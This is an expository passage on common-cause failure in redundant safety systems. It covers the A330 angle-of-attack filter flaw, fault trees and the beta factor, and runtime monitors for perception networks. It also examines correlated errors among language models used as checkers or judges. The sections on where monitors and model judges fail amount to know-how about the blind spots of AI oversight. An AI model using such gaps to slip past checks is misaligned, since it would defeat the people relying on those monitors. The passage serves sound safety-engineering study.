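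According to the ATSB's *In-flight upset* (2011), the trouble began in one of three units that supply the aircraft's angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air. If this angle becomes too large, the wing can stall, so the flight-control computers push the nose down. Two minutes before the accident, the unit began sending spikes (brief, very inaccurate values) marked as valid.

Taking the middle of the three values would have filtered out the spikes, and the computers did this for most measurements. For the angle of attack, Airbus had to allow for a shared location. Two of the three sensors sat close together on the right side of the fuselage, and when the aircraft slipped sideways they could both be wrong and outvote the correct one on the left. The computers therefore used the average of sensor 1 on the left and sensor 2 on the right, with the following filter:

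1. If sensor 1 or 2 differed too much from the middle value, the computers ignored the current readings and used the last good angle for 1.2 seconds.
2. If the difference lasted more than one second, they rejected the faulty unit for the rest of the flight.
3. Otherwise, at the end of the 1.2 seconds, they accepted the new average without comparing the three sensors.

A spike lasting less than a second started the waiting period. A second spike was present when that period ended, and it passed through unchecked. The computers averaged the spike of 50.6 degrees with the true angle of about 2.3 degrees and used the result, 26 degrees. They moved the elevators 10 degrees to bring the nose down, and for about two seconds the captain's control stick had no effect.

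Each flight-control computer contained a command channel, which calculated the movement, and a monitor channel, which repeated the calculation and compared the results. The channels had separate processors, memories and power supplies, and different teams had written their software. But both teams worked from the same specification, so both channels accepted the spike. The monitor raised a fault shortly afterwards, because the channels read the sensors at slightly different moments and the false angle didn't affect them simultaneously, but the aircraft was already pitching down. Other computers with the same filter took over, and the nose dropped again less than three minutes later.

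In *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, Littlewood and Rushby (2012) point out in a footnote that this software had no diverse backup. This is consistent with the ATSB's account, in which two teams programmed the same algorithm and no channel used a different one to derive the angle. The accident shows that writing an algorithm twice does not protect against a flaw in the algorithm, and that sensor processing can be a single point of failure for otherwise separate channels. It was not a failure of two diverse algorithms, and it does not show how common such flaws are. The ATSB knew of no other case in more than 28 million flight hours on the A330 and its sister model, the A340, and the filter was conventional software, not a learned component.

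### How engineers search for shared causes

The basic method is to trace each channel's decision back through everything it depends on: programs, settings, measurements, clock, power, and the documents and data its makers used. Anything that appears in both chains is a possible shared cause of failure. The trace usually has to go back more than one step, because channels with separate fuses may still draw power from the same battery.

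Engineers often record the result in a fault tree, a diagram that works backwards from an accident to the combinations of failures that could cause it. Let N be a failure of the camera network alone, L a failure of the lidar program alone, and S a failure of the wheel sensor that defeats both channels. The vehicle drives on towards an obstacle if

(N or S) and (L or S), which simplifies to S or (N and L).

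The wheel sensor can therefore cause the accident by itself. If N and L each have a probability of 0.001, S has a probability of 0.0001, and the three are independent, the system's pfd is about 0.000101. Someone who overlooked the connection would multiply the two channels' failure probabilities, 0.0011 each, and get 0.0000012, which is more than 80 times too low.

A fault tree contains only the failures its makers think of, so engineers also work forwards, listing how each part can fail and what would follow. This method is called failure mode and effects analysis. Airbus used both methods. Its safety assessment had identified the danger that a false angle of attack would cause a nose-down command the crew could not counteract, but the only cause it listed was two sensor units failing at once, with a probability below one in a billion per flight hour. The sensor manufacturer's analysis did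 not include repeated spikes. Airbus had introduced the waiting period late, after a test flight in December 1991 exposed a problem with the earlier filter. The ATSB concluded that engineers could probably have found the flaw by systematically trying all types of input in each of the filter's modes, especially at the transitions between them. In a separate notice, the ATSB (2011) records that wrong data from any one unit no longer affects the redesigned algorithm.

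For road vehicles, ISO 26262, the international standard on malfunctions in vehicle electronics, makes the search for shared causes a formal step. Its analysis of dependent failures covers both common causes and cascading failures, where one part's failure causes another's. If the network and the lidar program run on the same processor, for example, the network could use so much computing time that the lidar program answers too late. Analysts consider possible origins, such as faults in development, manufacturing or repair, environmental conditions, and shared external resources, and look for measures against each plausible one. Manufacturers have a practical reason to do this well, because the standard lets them divide a strict safety requirement between two parts built to less strict levels only if the parts are sufficiently independent. However, a network that runs as designed but misreads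 a scene has not malfunctioned under ISO 26262. A companion standard, ISO 21448, covers that problem, so engineers have to search for shared causes under both standards.

Nuclear engineers go further and assume that their search for shared causes of failure will miss some. IEC's *Nuclear power plants* (2007), a standard on common-cause failure, requires designers to avoid such failures in the most important control functions and to provide independent systems that can cope with one. In NUREG/CR-6303, a method published by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission in 1994, analysts divide a protection system into blocks, assume that all blocks with the same software fail together, and check for each kind of accident whether something different from the failed blocks can still handle it. The method distinguishes six kinds of diversity: in design, equipment, function, people, measured signals and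 software.

An analyst applying this method to the vehicle would first assume that every copy of the camera network fails, which leaves the lidar program to stop the vehicle. The analyst would then assume that the software processing the wheel speed fails, which leaves nothing to stop the vehicle. The analyst does not need to know how the software might fail, so the method is suitable for unexpected failures like the spikes near Learmonth.

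The Sizewell B reactor in Britain has two protection systems, either of which can shut it down. Littlewood and Rushby describe the main system as containing about 100,000 lines of code and the second as a much simpler hard-wired system that needs no software. Having such a backup follows the principle that nuclear regulators call defence in depth, under which, in the Commission's words as quoted by Ee and colleagues, "no single layer, no matter how robust, is exclusively relied upon".

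### The beta factor

After removing the shared causes they can find, engineers still need an allowance for the rest. The simplest is the beta-factor model, which assumes that a fixed fraction of each channel's failures, β, strikes all channels at once. If each of two channels has a pfd of Q, and either can bring the system to a safe state, then

joint pfd ≈ βQ + ((1 − β)Q)².

The first term covers the shared failures, and the second covers the remaining failures that coincide by chance. For Q = 0.001 and β = 5%, the shared term is 0.00005 and the second is 0.0000009, giving a total of about 0.000051. If one of the channels is the checker, it catches about 95% of the component's failures. The table shows other values of β and the effect of a third channel.

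| β | Joint pfd, two channels | Joint pfd, three channels |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 0.000001 | 0.000000001 |
| 1% | 0.000011 | 0.000010 |
| 5% | 0.000051 | 0.000050 |
| 10% | 0.000101 | 0.000100 |

Even a β of 1% makes the pair eleven times worse than independent channels. A third channel then brings almost no improvement, so reducing β helps more than adding channels.

For hardware, engineers can base β on records of how often pumps, valves or relays have failed together. IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, also offers a checklist meant for hardware failures. It awards points for measures such as physical separation and different technology, and converts the score into a β between about 0.5% and 10%.

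There are no comparable records for design faults, because each fault is different and engineers normally remove it once they find it. The existing evidence varies too widely to support a standard value of β. In Knight and Leveson's data, program 20 failed on every input that made program 8 fail, so β would be 100% for program 8's failures in that pair. It would be zero in any pair that included one of the six programs that never failed.

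The fraction may not stay fixed either. In the earlier worked example, 1% of demands were hard and each program failed on 10% of those, so β was about 10%. Halving the number of hard demands would halve each program's pfd and leave β unchanged. Halving each program's failure rate on the hard demands would also halve its pfd, but β would drop to about 5%. An engineer who knows only that both programs have become twice as reliable cannot tell which change has happened.

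With a learned component, β also depends on where the vehicle drives. Suppose the network misses 1,000 obstacles, 900 of them on clear nights and 100 in fog. The lidar program also misses 1% of the clear-night obstacles and half of those in fog, or 9 + 50 = 59 obstacles, so the shared fraction is 5.9%. In a foggier region where half of the network's failures occur in fog, the fraction rises to 25.5%, even though neither the network nor the lidar program has changed.

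Retraining the network can have a similar effect. If it eliminates all the night-time failures and none of those in fog, the network misses 100 obstacles instead of 1,000, but the number that the lidar program also misses falls only from 59 to 50. An engineer who still used the old fraction of 5.9% would expect both to miss only about six.

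## Diverse software: what an output can be checked against

A vehicle on the road has no human labels to compare a network's output with, so a checking program needs a substitute for the right answer. It can compare the output with a measurement from another sensor, with a rule that every correct output obeys, or with the network's own earlier outputs. It can also ignore the output and examine the driving conditions, the input image or the network's internal calculations. This choice determines which of the network's failures the program catches and which it shares.

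### A second method with another sensor

The most direct substitute is a second measurement of the same scene. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2025) surveys the checks that researchers have proposed for perception networks. One of them uses lidar to monitor a network that assigns every pixel of a camera image to a category such as road, car or building. The check compares these categories with the geometry of the laser points. For example, points that fall on "road" pixels should lie at about the height of the road surface. If they are a metre above it, the network has probably missed a solid object.

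Lidar is good at revealing missed objects because it depends on neither colour nor training images, but it doesn't catch semantic errors. A laser can locate a traffic light but cannot detect whether it is red, and Ferreira and colleagues conclude that simple sensors cannot monitor purely semantic tasks such as classification. The same limitation causes false alarms. An emergency braking system might need to stop the car for a pedestrian but only slow it for a moving vehicle. It cannot distinguish the two with a laser alone, so it has to stop for everything.

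Another check in the survey adds a second camera and runs the object detector on both images. If an object appears in only one result, the detector may have missed it in the other image. This catches errors that depend on the exact view, but it can miss errors caused by the network or the lighting, which are the same for both images. A different network, or even a language model, could replace the second copy of the detector, though its errors may still overlap with the first network's.

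### Rules for a correct output

Some outputs are impossible in any scene. In a simple camera, an object of height H at distance Z appears f × H / Z pixels high, where f is the focal length in pixels. With f = 1,000, an adult 1.7 metres tall standing 20 metres away should be 85 pixels high. If the network reports a pedestrian 300 pixels high at that distance, the person would have to be six metres tall, so either the label or the distance is wrong. Similarly, a pedestrian whose reported position moves five metres in a tenth of a second would be moving at 50 metres per second, which is faster than anyone can run.

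A programmer can write such rules in a few lines, and a colleague can inspect them. Some developers instead learn the usual size of a detection in each part of the image. They then don't have to work out the geometry, but the check depends on the training images. Rules can also apply to the planned action. Bloomfield and Rushby mention REDriver, a program that compares a self-driving car's planned path with Chinese traffic laws.

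Unlike the lidar braking program, most of these rules take their facts from the network's own list, so they cannot reveal a missing pedestrian.

### Agreement between successive outputs

Real objects do not vanish and reappear several times a second, so a monitor can raise an alarm when a detection flickers or its label keeps changing. Such a monitor could have raised an alarm at the changing labels in the Uber accident. Predicting an object's position works best where motion is regular, as on a production line. Ferreira and colleagues describe a production-line monitor that learns where an object should be at each moment and discards detections elsewhere.

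Comparing the network's outputs on successive images does not reveal a steady error or an object that the network has never detected. Two successive images show nearly the same scene, and the same network processes both, so a failure on one makes a failure on the next much more likely. A camera that takes 30 images a second therefore does not give the network 30 independent chances to detect a pedestrian. Waiting for more images also uses up some of the distance the vehicle needs to stop.

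### Conditions of use and unfamiliar images

A check on the operating conditions detects use of the network outside them, such as at night or off the motorway, but not errors the network makes in permitted conditions. If the developers defined those conditions wrongly, the check will be wrong in the same way. According to Ferreira and colleagues, checks on the input alone work well when the domain is clearly defined and the network is reliably correct within it. A network that interprets camera images of the road is unlikely to be that reliable.

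The simplest novelty checks compare an image's statistics, such as brightness and noise, with those of the training images. This can reveal a faulty sensor or fog, but not unusual content, such as an overturned lorry in fine weather. An autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short code and then rebuilds the image from it, may do better. It is trained on the same images as the perception network, so it rebuilds similar images well, and the checker raises an alarm if the rebuilt image differs from the original by more than a set threshold. But the two networks can learn different features from the same images, so an image that the autoencoder rebuilds well may still mislead the perception network.

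An unfamiliar image is not always one that the network gets wrong. Vardal, Hawkins and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Run-time Safety Monitors for Machine Learning components*, therefore trained a monitor on the network's measured performance. They took a network that reads road signs and degraded its test images with haze and blur. To add haze, they mixed each pixel's colour x with a haze colour C:

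x′ = (1 − ε)x + εC,

where ε runs from 0 (no haze) to 1 (nothing but haze). For each combination of haze and blur they measured the network's accuracy on a whole batch of images, then gave every image in the batch the same label. Accuracy above 70% meant normal driving, 40% to 70% meant reduced speed, and anything lower meant an end to automated driving. A second network learned to predict these labels from the images.

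Since the labels describe batches, the monitor learns to recognise bad conditions rather than individual errors. With Vardal and colleagues' example thresholds, even a perfect monitor could permit normal driving while the network misread almost three signs in ten.

### Signals from inside the network

A network that sorts objects into classes calculates a raw score z for each class and converts the scores into percentages with a formula called softmax:

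confidence in class i = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(zₙ)).

The softmax formula turns scores of 6, 1 and 0 for three classes into a confidence of 99.1% for the first. It only compares the classes with one another, so the percentages add up to 100 even if the object belongs to none of them. *Inherent Diverse Redundant Safety Mechanisms for AI-based Software Elements in Automotive Applications* (Pitale, Abbaspour and Upadhyay, 2024) describes a common correction, temperature scaling, which first divides the scores by a constant. Dividing by 3 lowers the 99.1% to 75.5%, but the first class still ranks highest, even if it is wrong.

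Other monitors examine the values that the network calculates on the way to its answer. A box monitor, for example, works as follows:

1. During development, it records these values for detections that were correct.
2. It groups similar detections and stores the lowest and highest value of each number in a group. These ranges form a "box".
3. In operation, it raises an alarm if a new detection falls outside every box.

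Monte Carlo dropout runs the network repeatedly on one image, randomly switching off different units each time. If the outputs vary widely, the monitor treats the result as uncertain. Pitale and colleagues report that a dependable estimate takes tens or hundreds of runs, which may be too slow for a moving vehicle.

These monitors can catch errors on images that look ordinary, because the network's internal values may still be unusual. But they depend entirely on the network. If it has learned to treat snow as evidence of a bear, a husky in the snow may produce the same internal values as a real bear. Ferreira and colleagues found that monitors based on confidence scores are promising for detecting unfamiliar inputs but do worse at detecting the network's errors. Researchers also disagree about which layer to monitor. In an earlier benchmark by Ferreira, several methods performed poorly despite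 good results in the papers that introduced them.

### A familiar scene that the network misreads

Suppose a man in a white coat stands in the vehicle's lane on a clear afternoon, in front of a white van parked at the kerb. The training data contains thousands of similar streets. The network treats the man as part of the van, reports a parked van with 98% confidence, and reports no object in the lane.

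| Check | Likely result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Lidar braking program | Catches the error | The laser detects something in the lane, where the list shows nothing |
| Second camera, same network | Probably misses it | Both images show white against white |
| Size and speed rules | Miss it | The van on the list has a normal size and does not move |
| Successive outputs | Usually miss it | The network repeats the error in every image |
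| Operating conditions | Misses it | The weather is clear and the road is an approved one |
| Novelty | Misses it | The image resembles the training images |
| Internal signals | Probably miss it | Confidence is high, and a monitor that examines detections has none of the man to examine |

The check on successive outputs could still help if the man walked into the lane from the pavement, because the network might have listed him earlier and his sudden disappearance from its output would then be suspicious. Lidar is the most reliable check here because it adds information about the road that the camera and the network did not supply.

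If the network instead reads a red traffic light as green with 98% confidence, all seven checks may miss the error, because the laser measurements are the same for either colour. Engineers would need another source for the colour, such as a radio message from the traffic light.

### Three monitors for a landing aircraft

Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, combined three of these checks and measured how many errors they caught. Safety engineers and machine-learning researchers had developed such monitors separately, with overlapping terms, so the study first defines each one by what it should reject:

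- An operational design domain (ODD) monitor rejects images from outside the conditions for which the developers designed the system.
- An out-of-distribution (OOD) monitor rejects images that belong to those conditions but do not resemble the training images. It examines only the input.
- An out-of-model-scope (OMS) monitor looks for signs of an error in the network's internal values or output.

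The model scope is the set of inputs on which a particular network is right. Nobody can map it completely, because that would require knowing the right answer for every possible input. The definitions also separate strange images from ordinary images that the network misreads, two problems that many earlier papers treated as one. An alarm based on the network's internal values cannot distinguish between the two, so Dario and colleagues count all such methods as out-of-model-scope (OMS) monitors.

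The test case was a network that finds the runway in images from an aircraft's forward camera, so that other software can calculate the aircraft's position. The researchers trained a small object detector on 6,410 synthetic images of 22 runways and tested it on 2,212 synthetic images of 79 others. They counted a result as wrong if the network missed the runway or drew a box in the wrong place. A box was in the right place if its overlap with the true box was at least 70% of the total area the two boxes covered.

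Each image passed through the monitors in sequence. The ODD monitor checked that the aircraft was on a normal approach, between 0.08 and 3 nautical miles from the runway, no more than 4 degrees to either side, and within limits for descent angle and attitude. It used position data stored with each image. In flight, satellite and inertial sensors would supply this data. The OOD monitor measured brightness, saturation, the variety of pixel values and the number of edges, and rejected an image if any of these was extreme compared with the training images. After the network had processed the image, a box monitor compared values from the network's last layer before the output with those from correct detections.

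The table shows the results. The last two columns give percentages of all images, and the coverage figures follow from them.

| Monitors | Coverage | Wrong results accepted | Correct results rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 20.2% | 0% |
| ODD | 23% | 15.6% | 15.9% |
| OOD | 20% | 16.1% | 15.0% |
| OMS | 20% | 16.2% | 6.6% |
| All three | 48% | 10.5% | 31.1% |

With all three monitors, the share of images with an undetected error fell by almost half. However, the monitors rejected 41% of all images, and 17.7% of the results they accepted were still wrong, compared with 20.2% without any monitor. Rejecting 41% of the images at random would have caught 41% of the errors, not much less than the 48% the monitors caught. Only the OMS monitor did clearly better than chance, rejecting 11% of all images but 20% of the wrong results. The comparison is a little unfair to the ODD monitor, because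 rejecting an image taken from outside the approved approach counts as a false alarm if the network's result happens to be correct, even though the developers never meant the network to work there.

Dario and colleagues call the three monitors complementary, and the figures support this. Individually, the monitors missed 77%, 80% and 80% of the errors. All three missed 52% of the errors, close to the 49% expected if their misses were independent. Monitors that examine position, image statistics and internal values apparently share few weaknesses.

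In a second experiment, the researchers added brightness, fog, noise and two kinds of blur to the same images. With the heaviest noise, the network was wrong on 82% of the images, but the OMS monitor caught only about 6% of these errors. The noise had disturbed both the network and the values the monitor relied on. The OOD monitor rejected every one of these images, but it also rejected nearly every image with the lightest noise, although the network was still right on 68% of those. With a medium amount of frosted-glass blur, the OOD monitor caught only about 16% of the errors.

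The study used deliberately simple monitors and judged each image separately, although an aircraft takes many images during a landing. Better monitors might improve the results. Dario and colleagues consider the system unavailable too often for safety-critical use.

### Combining alarms

In the landing study, an alarm from any one monitor was enough to reject an image. Pitale and colleagues argue that this rule, which they call one out of three, misses fewer failures than a majority rule of two out of three but raises more false alarms. They had not yet tested this, but a calculation shows the size of the effect. Suppose each monitor catches 60% of failures and rejects 5% of acceptable outputs, and the monitors' alarms are independent.

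| Rule | Failures missed | Acceptable outputs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| One monitor alone | 40% | 5% |
| Any one of three | 6.4% | 14.3% |
| Two of three | 35.2% | 0.7% |
| All three | 78.4% | 0.01% |

The any-one rule depends heavily on the monitors being independent. Suppose that 30% of failures are familiar-looking images that all three monitors miss, and that the monitors are independent on the rest. Each monitor still catches 60% of failures overall, but the any-one rule now misses 30.2% instead of 6.4%, while the majority rule misses 33.9%. In this case, the majority rule misses only slightly more failures than the any-one rule and raises a twentieth as many false alarms.

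In the landing study, rejecting an image only when at least two of the three monitors rejected it would have cut the correct results rejected from 31.1% to about 5.8% of images, but it would have caught only about 12% of the network's errors. These figures can be calculated from the results that Dario and colleagues report for each pair of monitors. An image that only one monitor rejects counts towards two of the three pairs, while an image that two or three reject counts towards all of them. Adding the pair totals and subtracting twice the total for all three monitors therefore leaves the images that a majority rejected.

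The landing monitors mostly caught different errors, so two of them seldom agreed. Requiring a majority makes sense when monitors look for the same failure and sometimes raise false alarms, but it is a poor choice when they look for different failures, because only one of them may be able to detect a particular error.

A weighted score allows for such differences. Each monitor gives a score s between 0 and 1, and the checker rejects the output if the weighted average exceeds a threshold:

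score = (w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + w₃s₃) / (w₁ + w₂ + w₃).

Pitale and colleagues give a weighted-average formula for combining the predictions of several networks, and it can also combine alarms. Suppose the lidar program gives a score of 0.9 and two image monitors give 0.1 each. With equal weights the average is 0.37, so a checker with a threshold of 0.5 accepts the output. If the lidar program has three times the weight of each image monitor, the average is 0.58 and the checker rejects the output. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but causes the checker to miss more failures. Engineers need examples of real failures to choose the weights well, and a good network produces few.

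The design that Pitale and colleagues propose also shows why the number of monitors can be misleading. Two of its monitoring methods search the network's internal values for outliers, and another adds a "reject" class to the network's output. Pitale and colleagues suggest that using different mathematical formulas may make the methods diverse. But these methods all depend on what the same network has learned, so they may all miss a man whom the network mistakes for part of a van.

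### The argument for simple guards

Bloomfield and Rushby would not rely on monitors like these for the final protection. They call a component that checks a system in operation a guard, and their argument for conventional guards has five premises:

1. Failures of a critical system must be extremely rare, and testing alone cannot show that they are.
2. The remaining confidence has to come from a nearly complete understanding of how the system works, what could make it dangerous and how its design prevents this.
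3. Nobody can understand a large learned component that well.
4. Engineers can state some conditions for safety and check them in the situations that actually occur.
5. A guard that makes these checks can be simple enough for engineers to understand and assure by conventional methods.

They conclude that safety should depend on the guard, with as little trust as possible in the learned component.

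Other researchers dispute the third premise most directly, since many hope to establish the reliability of learned components through careful training and analysis. Bloomfield and Rushby see merit in this work and describe a range of positions between that view and their own. They note progress in linking concepts to groups of artificial neurons but consider it far short of the understanding they require. Their argument would be much weaker if researchers reached that understanding.

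The fifth premise is easier to accept, but an assured guard protects only against the failures that its conditions cover. Dario and colleagues point out that engineers can verify and certify rule-based ODD monitors. But the ODD monitor in the landing study caught only 23% of the network's errors. Flawless code would not raise that figure, because a correct approach path is weak evidence that the network has found the runway.

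### The guard's model of the world

Bloomfield and Rushby themselves raise the most serious objection, which concerns the fourth premise. To judge whether an action is safe, a guard needs a model of its surroundings. In a car, this includes a local model of where the road, vehicles and people are, and a domain model of how they move and how quickly the car can brake. Engineers can write the domain model from physics. But the local model usually comes from learned perception, so the guard depends on the same component that, according to the third premise, nobody can understand well enough.

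The first approach in *Models are Central to AI Assurance* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) is to build guards that need only a very simple model. Its example is automatic emergency braking with radar, which engineers can assure for a narrow task such as avoiding forward collisions on highways below 80 miles per hour. Sometimes the designer can also simplify the surroundings, for example by running a driverless shuttle on its own isolated track, where it does not need to recognise cyclists.

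A guard such as emergency braking covers few dangers and intervenes abruptly. Bloomfield and Rushby cite tests by the American Automobile Association in which existing emergency brakes were somewhat effective against rear-end collisions but did nothing to prevent sideways collisions at intersections. A sudden stop can also cause an accident.

They therefore recommend another layer between the main system and the emergency brake. This layer also uses learned perception, but preferably with its own sensors or software and a simpler model. Suppose the main system classifies an object ahead as a cardboard box and prepares to drive over it. The emergency brake would detect an unidentified obstacle at close range and brake hard. The middle layer could treat it as a possible danger much earlier and change lanes. Nuclear plants use a similar sequence, in which a limitation system is designed to keep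 the reactor within safe bounds so that the shutdown system seldom has to act.

Nobody can fully assure the middle layer, but it only has to make emergency braking rare enough to be tolerable. Engineers can test this by counting how often the brake operates with and without the layer. The safety guarantee still comes from the brake and covers only the collisions that the brake can prevent. To avoid a side collision at an intersection, the car may depend on two learned models whose errors overlap to an unknown extent.

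To cover more dangers, Bloomfield and Rushby suggest several emergency guards, each for a narrow set of conditions that they call a micro-ODD. One might use radar in slow traffic, while another might look further ahead on the highway and reduce speed earlier. Running them all at once could cause too many false alarms, so a selector would activate the right one. They expect the selector to need machine learning, but they think its task is simple enough that engineers might be able to establish its reliability. That reliability matters because a selector that mistakes a city street for a highway could switch off the guard the car needs.

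In the longer term, Bloomfield and Rushby hope for a better way to build the main model. Present systems mostly work from sensor data to objects. A system based on predictive processing, a theory of human perception, would instead use its model to predict the sensor data, then correct the model when the prediction fails. For example, if a vehicle that the system has been following suddenly disappears, the system could infer that a white lorry, hard to see against the clouds, has come between them. It could then slow down or change lanes before any sensor had identified the lorry. They expect this design to justify only modest confidence for now, so they would still keep the conventional emergency guard.

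## Checking one learned model with another

A second trained network can check outputs for which nobody can write a rule, because it also learns from examples. It can check whether a traffic light is red, for example, or whether a written answer to a legal question is right.

The second model can answer the same question itself, and a program then compares the two answers, or it can act as a judge that accepts or rejects the first model's answer. Both methods depend on the second model not repeating the first one's mistakes. Some inputs are hard for any model, just as some demands are hard for any programmer, but there are also causes of shared failure specific to trained models.

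### What two models may have in common

The most obvious reason two learned models make the same mistakes is that they learned from similar data. If two networks have both learned from street scenes with hardly any wheelchairs, both may be poor at detecting a person in one. Spiro (2026) points out in *The Oracle's Fingerprint* that language models share even more of their training data, because all the major ones learn from large parts of the public internet. Spiro suggests two further causes. Developers adjust these models using people's ratings of their answers, which may push them towards similar habits, and most of the models share a basic architecture, the arrangement of layers through which a network processes its input.

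Many developers also start from a base model, a network already trained on a large, general collection of data, and train it further for their own task. Two products with different names can therefore have the same mistakes because they started from the same base model.

One model's outputs can also become another's training data. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, used 12 pairs of language models and 15 tasks. They trained the larger model in each pair on the smaller model's answers and, separately, on the true answers. Of the questions that the smaller model got wrong and the larger one got right after training on the true answers, the larger model got only 72% right when trained on the smaller model's answers. Some of the other 28% would probably have changed between any two training runs, but the result suggests that a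 model picks up some of the errors of the model that produced its training data. A developer who uses the obstacle network to label the checker's training images saves a lot of labour but risks passing some of the network's errors on to the checker.

### Three measures and ten questions

Suppose a component and two possible checkers, X and Y, each answer ten questions with four options. Wrong answers are in bold.

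| Question | Correct | Component | Checker X | Checker Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | A | **B** | A |
| 2 | C | C | C | C |
| 3 | B | B | B | B |
| 4 | D | D | D | D |
| 5 | A | A | A | A |
| 6 | B | B | B | B |
| 7 | C | C | C | C |
| 8 | D | **A** | **A** | D |
| 9 | B | **C** | **C** | B |
| 10 | A | **D** | **B** | **D** |

Raw agreement is the share of questions on which two models give the same answer. Agreement when both are wrong is the same share, counted only over the questions that both models get wrong. With four options per question, two models that pick at random among the three wrong answers would match a third of the time.

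Corrected agreement compares raw agreement with what two independent models of the same accuracy would reach by chance. If the accuracies are a₁ and a₂, then

expected agreement = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂) / 3,

corrected agreement = (raw agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

For checker X, the expected agreement is 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4 / 3 = 0.46. The first term covers questions that both models get right, and the second covers questions where they give the same wrong answer. The corrected agreement is (0.80 − 0.46) / 0.54 = 0.63. A value of 0 means that the models agree as often as independent ones would, and 1 means that they always agree.

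| | Checker X | Checker Y |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 60% | 90% |
| Raw agreement with the component | 80% | 80% |
| Agreement when both are wrong | 67% | 100% |
| Corrected agreement | 0.63 | 0.44 |
| Component errors revealed by a disagreement | 1 of 3 | 2 of 3 |

Raw agreement is the same for both checkers, although Y reveals twice as many errors. Most agreement comes from questions that both models get right, so it rises with accuracy whether or not the models share mistakes. When two models are each right 99% of the time, agreement differs by only two percentage points between a checker that reveals every error and one that reveals none. The models agree on 98% of questions if they never fail together, and on 100% if they always make the same mistakes.

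Agreement when both are wrong ranks the two checkers in the wrong order because it leaves out how often both are wrong. To find the share of the component's errors that pass a comparison, an engineer has to multiply the share of those errors on which the checker is also wrong by the agreement when both are wrong. This gives 67% for X (3/3 × 2/3) and 33% for Y (1/3 × 1). Many studies report only the agreement when both are wrong, so their results do not measure coverage.

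The corrected measure above simplifies one that Goel and colleagues call chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement. Their version uses each model's confidence in every option instead of only its top answer. If one model gives red 51% and green 49%, and another gives red 49% and green 51%, they choose different colours but hardly differ, and the full measure reflects this.

### Errors across hundreds of language models

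In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared language models' answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards. On the first, with 349 models and 12,032 questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time on average, against 13% by chance. On the second, with 71 models and 14,042 questions, they did so 60% of the time, against 33% by chance. The researchers also had 20 models rate how well 60 CVs fitted 30 job descriptions, and found that the models' ratings tended to differ from human ratings in the same direction.

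On the larger leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, sharing a developer raised their agreement by about 7 percentage points, and sharing an architecture raised it by about 8. But two models of average accuracy that shared neither still agreed about 40% of the time when both were wrong, so most of the excess over chance remained. Buyers also can't see some links between models. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, and Kim and colleagues knew of no published connection between them.

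More accurate models also shared more errors, even after accounting for developer and architecture. Goel and colleagues found the same trend with their corrected measure. They sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared each model only with those in its band from other developers. Corrected agreement rose with accuracy on both sets of questions they used. Harder questions explained little of the rise, and the trend was not clearly absent in models with an unusual architecture. Replacing a checker with a more accurate model will therefore reduce its errors, but the remaining ones may overlap more with the component's.

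Shared errors also distort the scores when one model judges another. Kim and colleagues used the most accurate model from each of several developers as a judge and counted other models' answers as correct if they matched the judge's. The judges overrated weaker models, because errors they shared with the judge counted as correct answers. They underrated stronger models, because a correct answer counted as wrong when the judge's own answer was wrong.

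Goel and colleagues tested nine models as judges, which had to accept or reject free-text answers from 39 models to 8,707 questions without seeing the correct answers. Judges tended to give higher scores to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84, where 1 is perfect. Differences in accuracy explained part of this, but correlations between 0.35 and 0.65 remained after the researchers removed the effect of accuracy. For example, the judge Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model in the same family, and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although the Llama model had scored ten points higher on the same questions in multiple-choice form.

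### Predicting which models fail together

To choose a checker, an engineer would like to know in advance which models share errors. Developers seldom publish enough about how they made a model, so Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, looked for traces of it in the models' writing. They collected about 190,000 answers from 38 models to 100 open-ended prompts, then measured how much a compression program gained from having two models' texts together. If C(x) is the compressed size of a text, the distance between texts x and y is

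(C(xy) − smaller of C(x) and C(y)) / larger of C(x) and C(y).

Suppose two texts compress to 100 and 120 kilobytes separately and to 150 together. Their distance is (150 − 100) / 120, or 0.42. The distance is close to 0 for two copies of one text and close to 1 for texts with no patterns in common. Tieman and Markou repeated the measurement on scrambled texts and removed the part of the distance due only to how often each character occurred.

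On ten separate benchmarks, models chose the same wrong answers less often when the remaining distance between their texts was larger, even after allowing for accuracy and for how similar the texts were in meaning. The correlation was −0.216 (95% interval −0.309 to −0.122) and was negative on all ten benchmarks, but it is weak, accounting for only about 5% of the variation in how the pairs rank. On a scale where 0 is chance, shared failure fell from 0.167 among the closest pairs to 0.086 among the most distant, so even the most distant pairs failed together more than independent models would. Tieman and Markou did not test whether a system built from distant models makes fewer errors. Their measure might help an engineer shortlist models, but it could not replace a count of joint failures.

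### When a panel of models votes

If one checker shares too many errors with the component, a developer might add more checkers and take a majority vote. Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues tried this in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) with 15 models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, on 305 multiple-choice questions that legal experts had reviewed. The majority vote was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was right on 90.5%. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

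The majority vote was more accurate than 11 of the 15 models, which averaged about 75% accuracy, so voting again gave some protection against choosing a poor model. But if 15 models of that accuracy had made errors independently, their majority vote would almost always have been right. On 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, but no voting rule could have shown which one.

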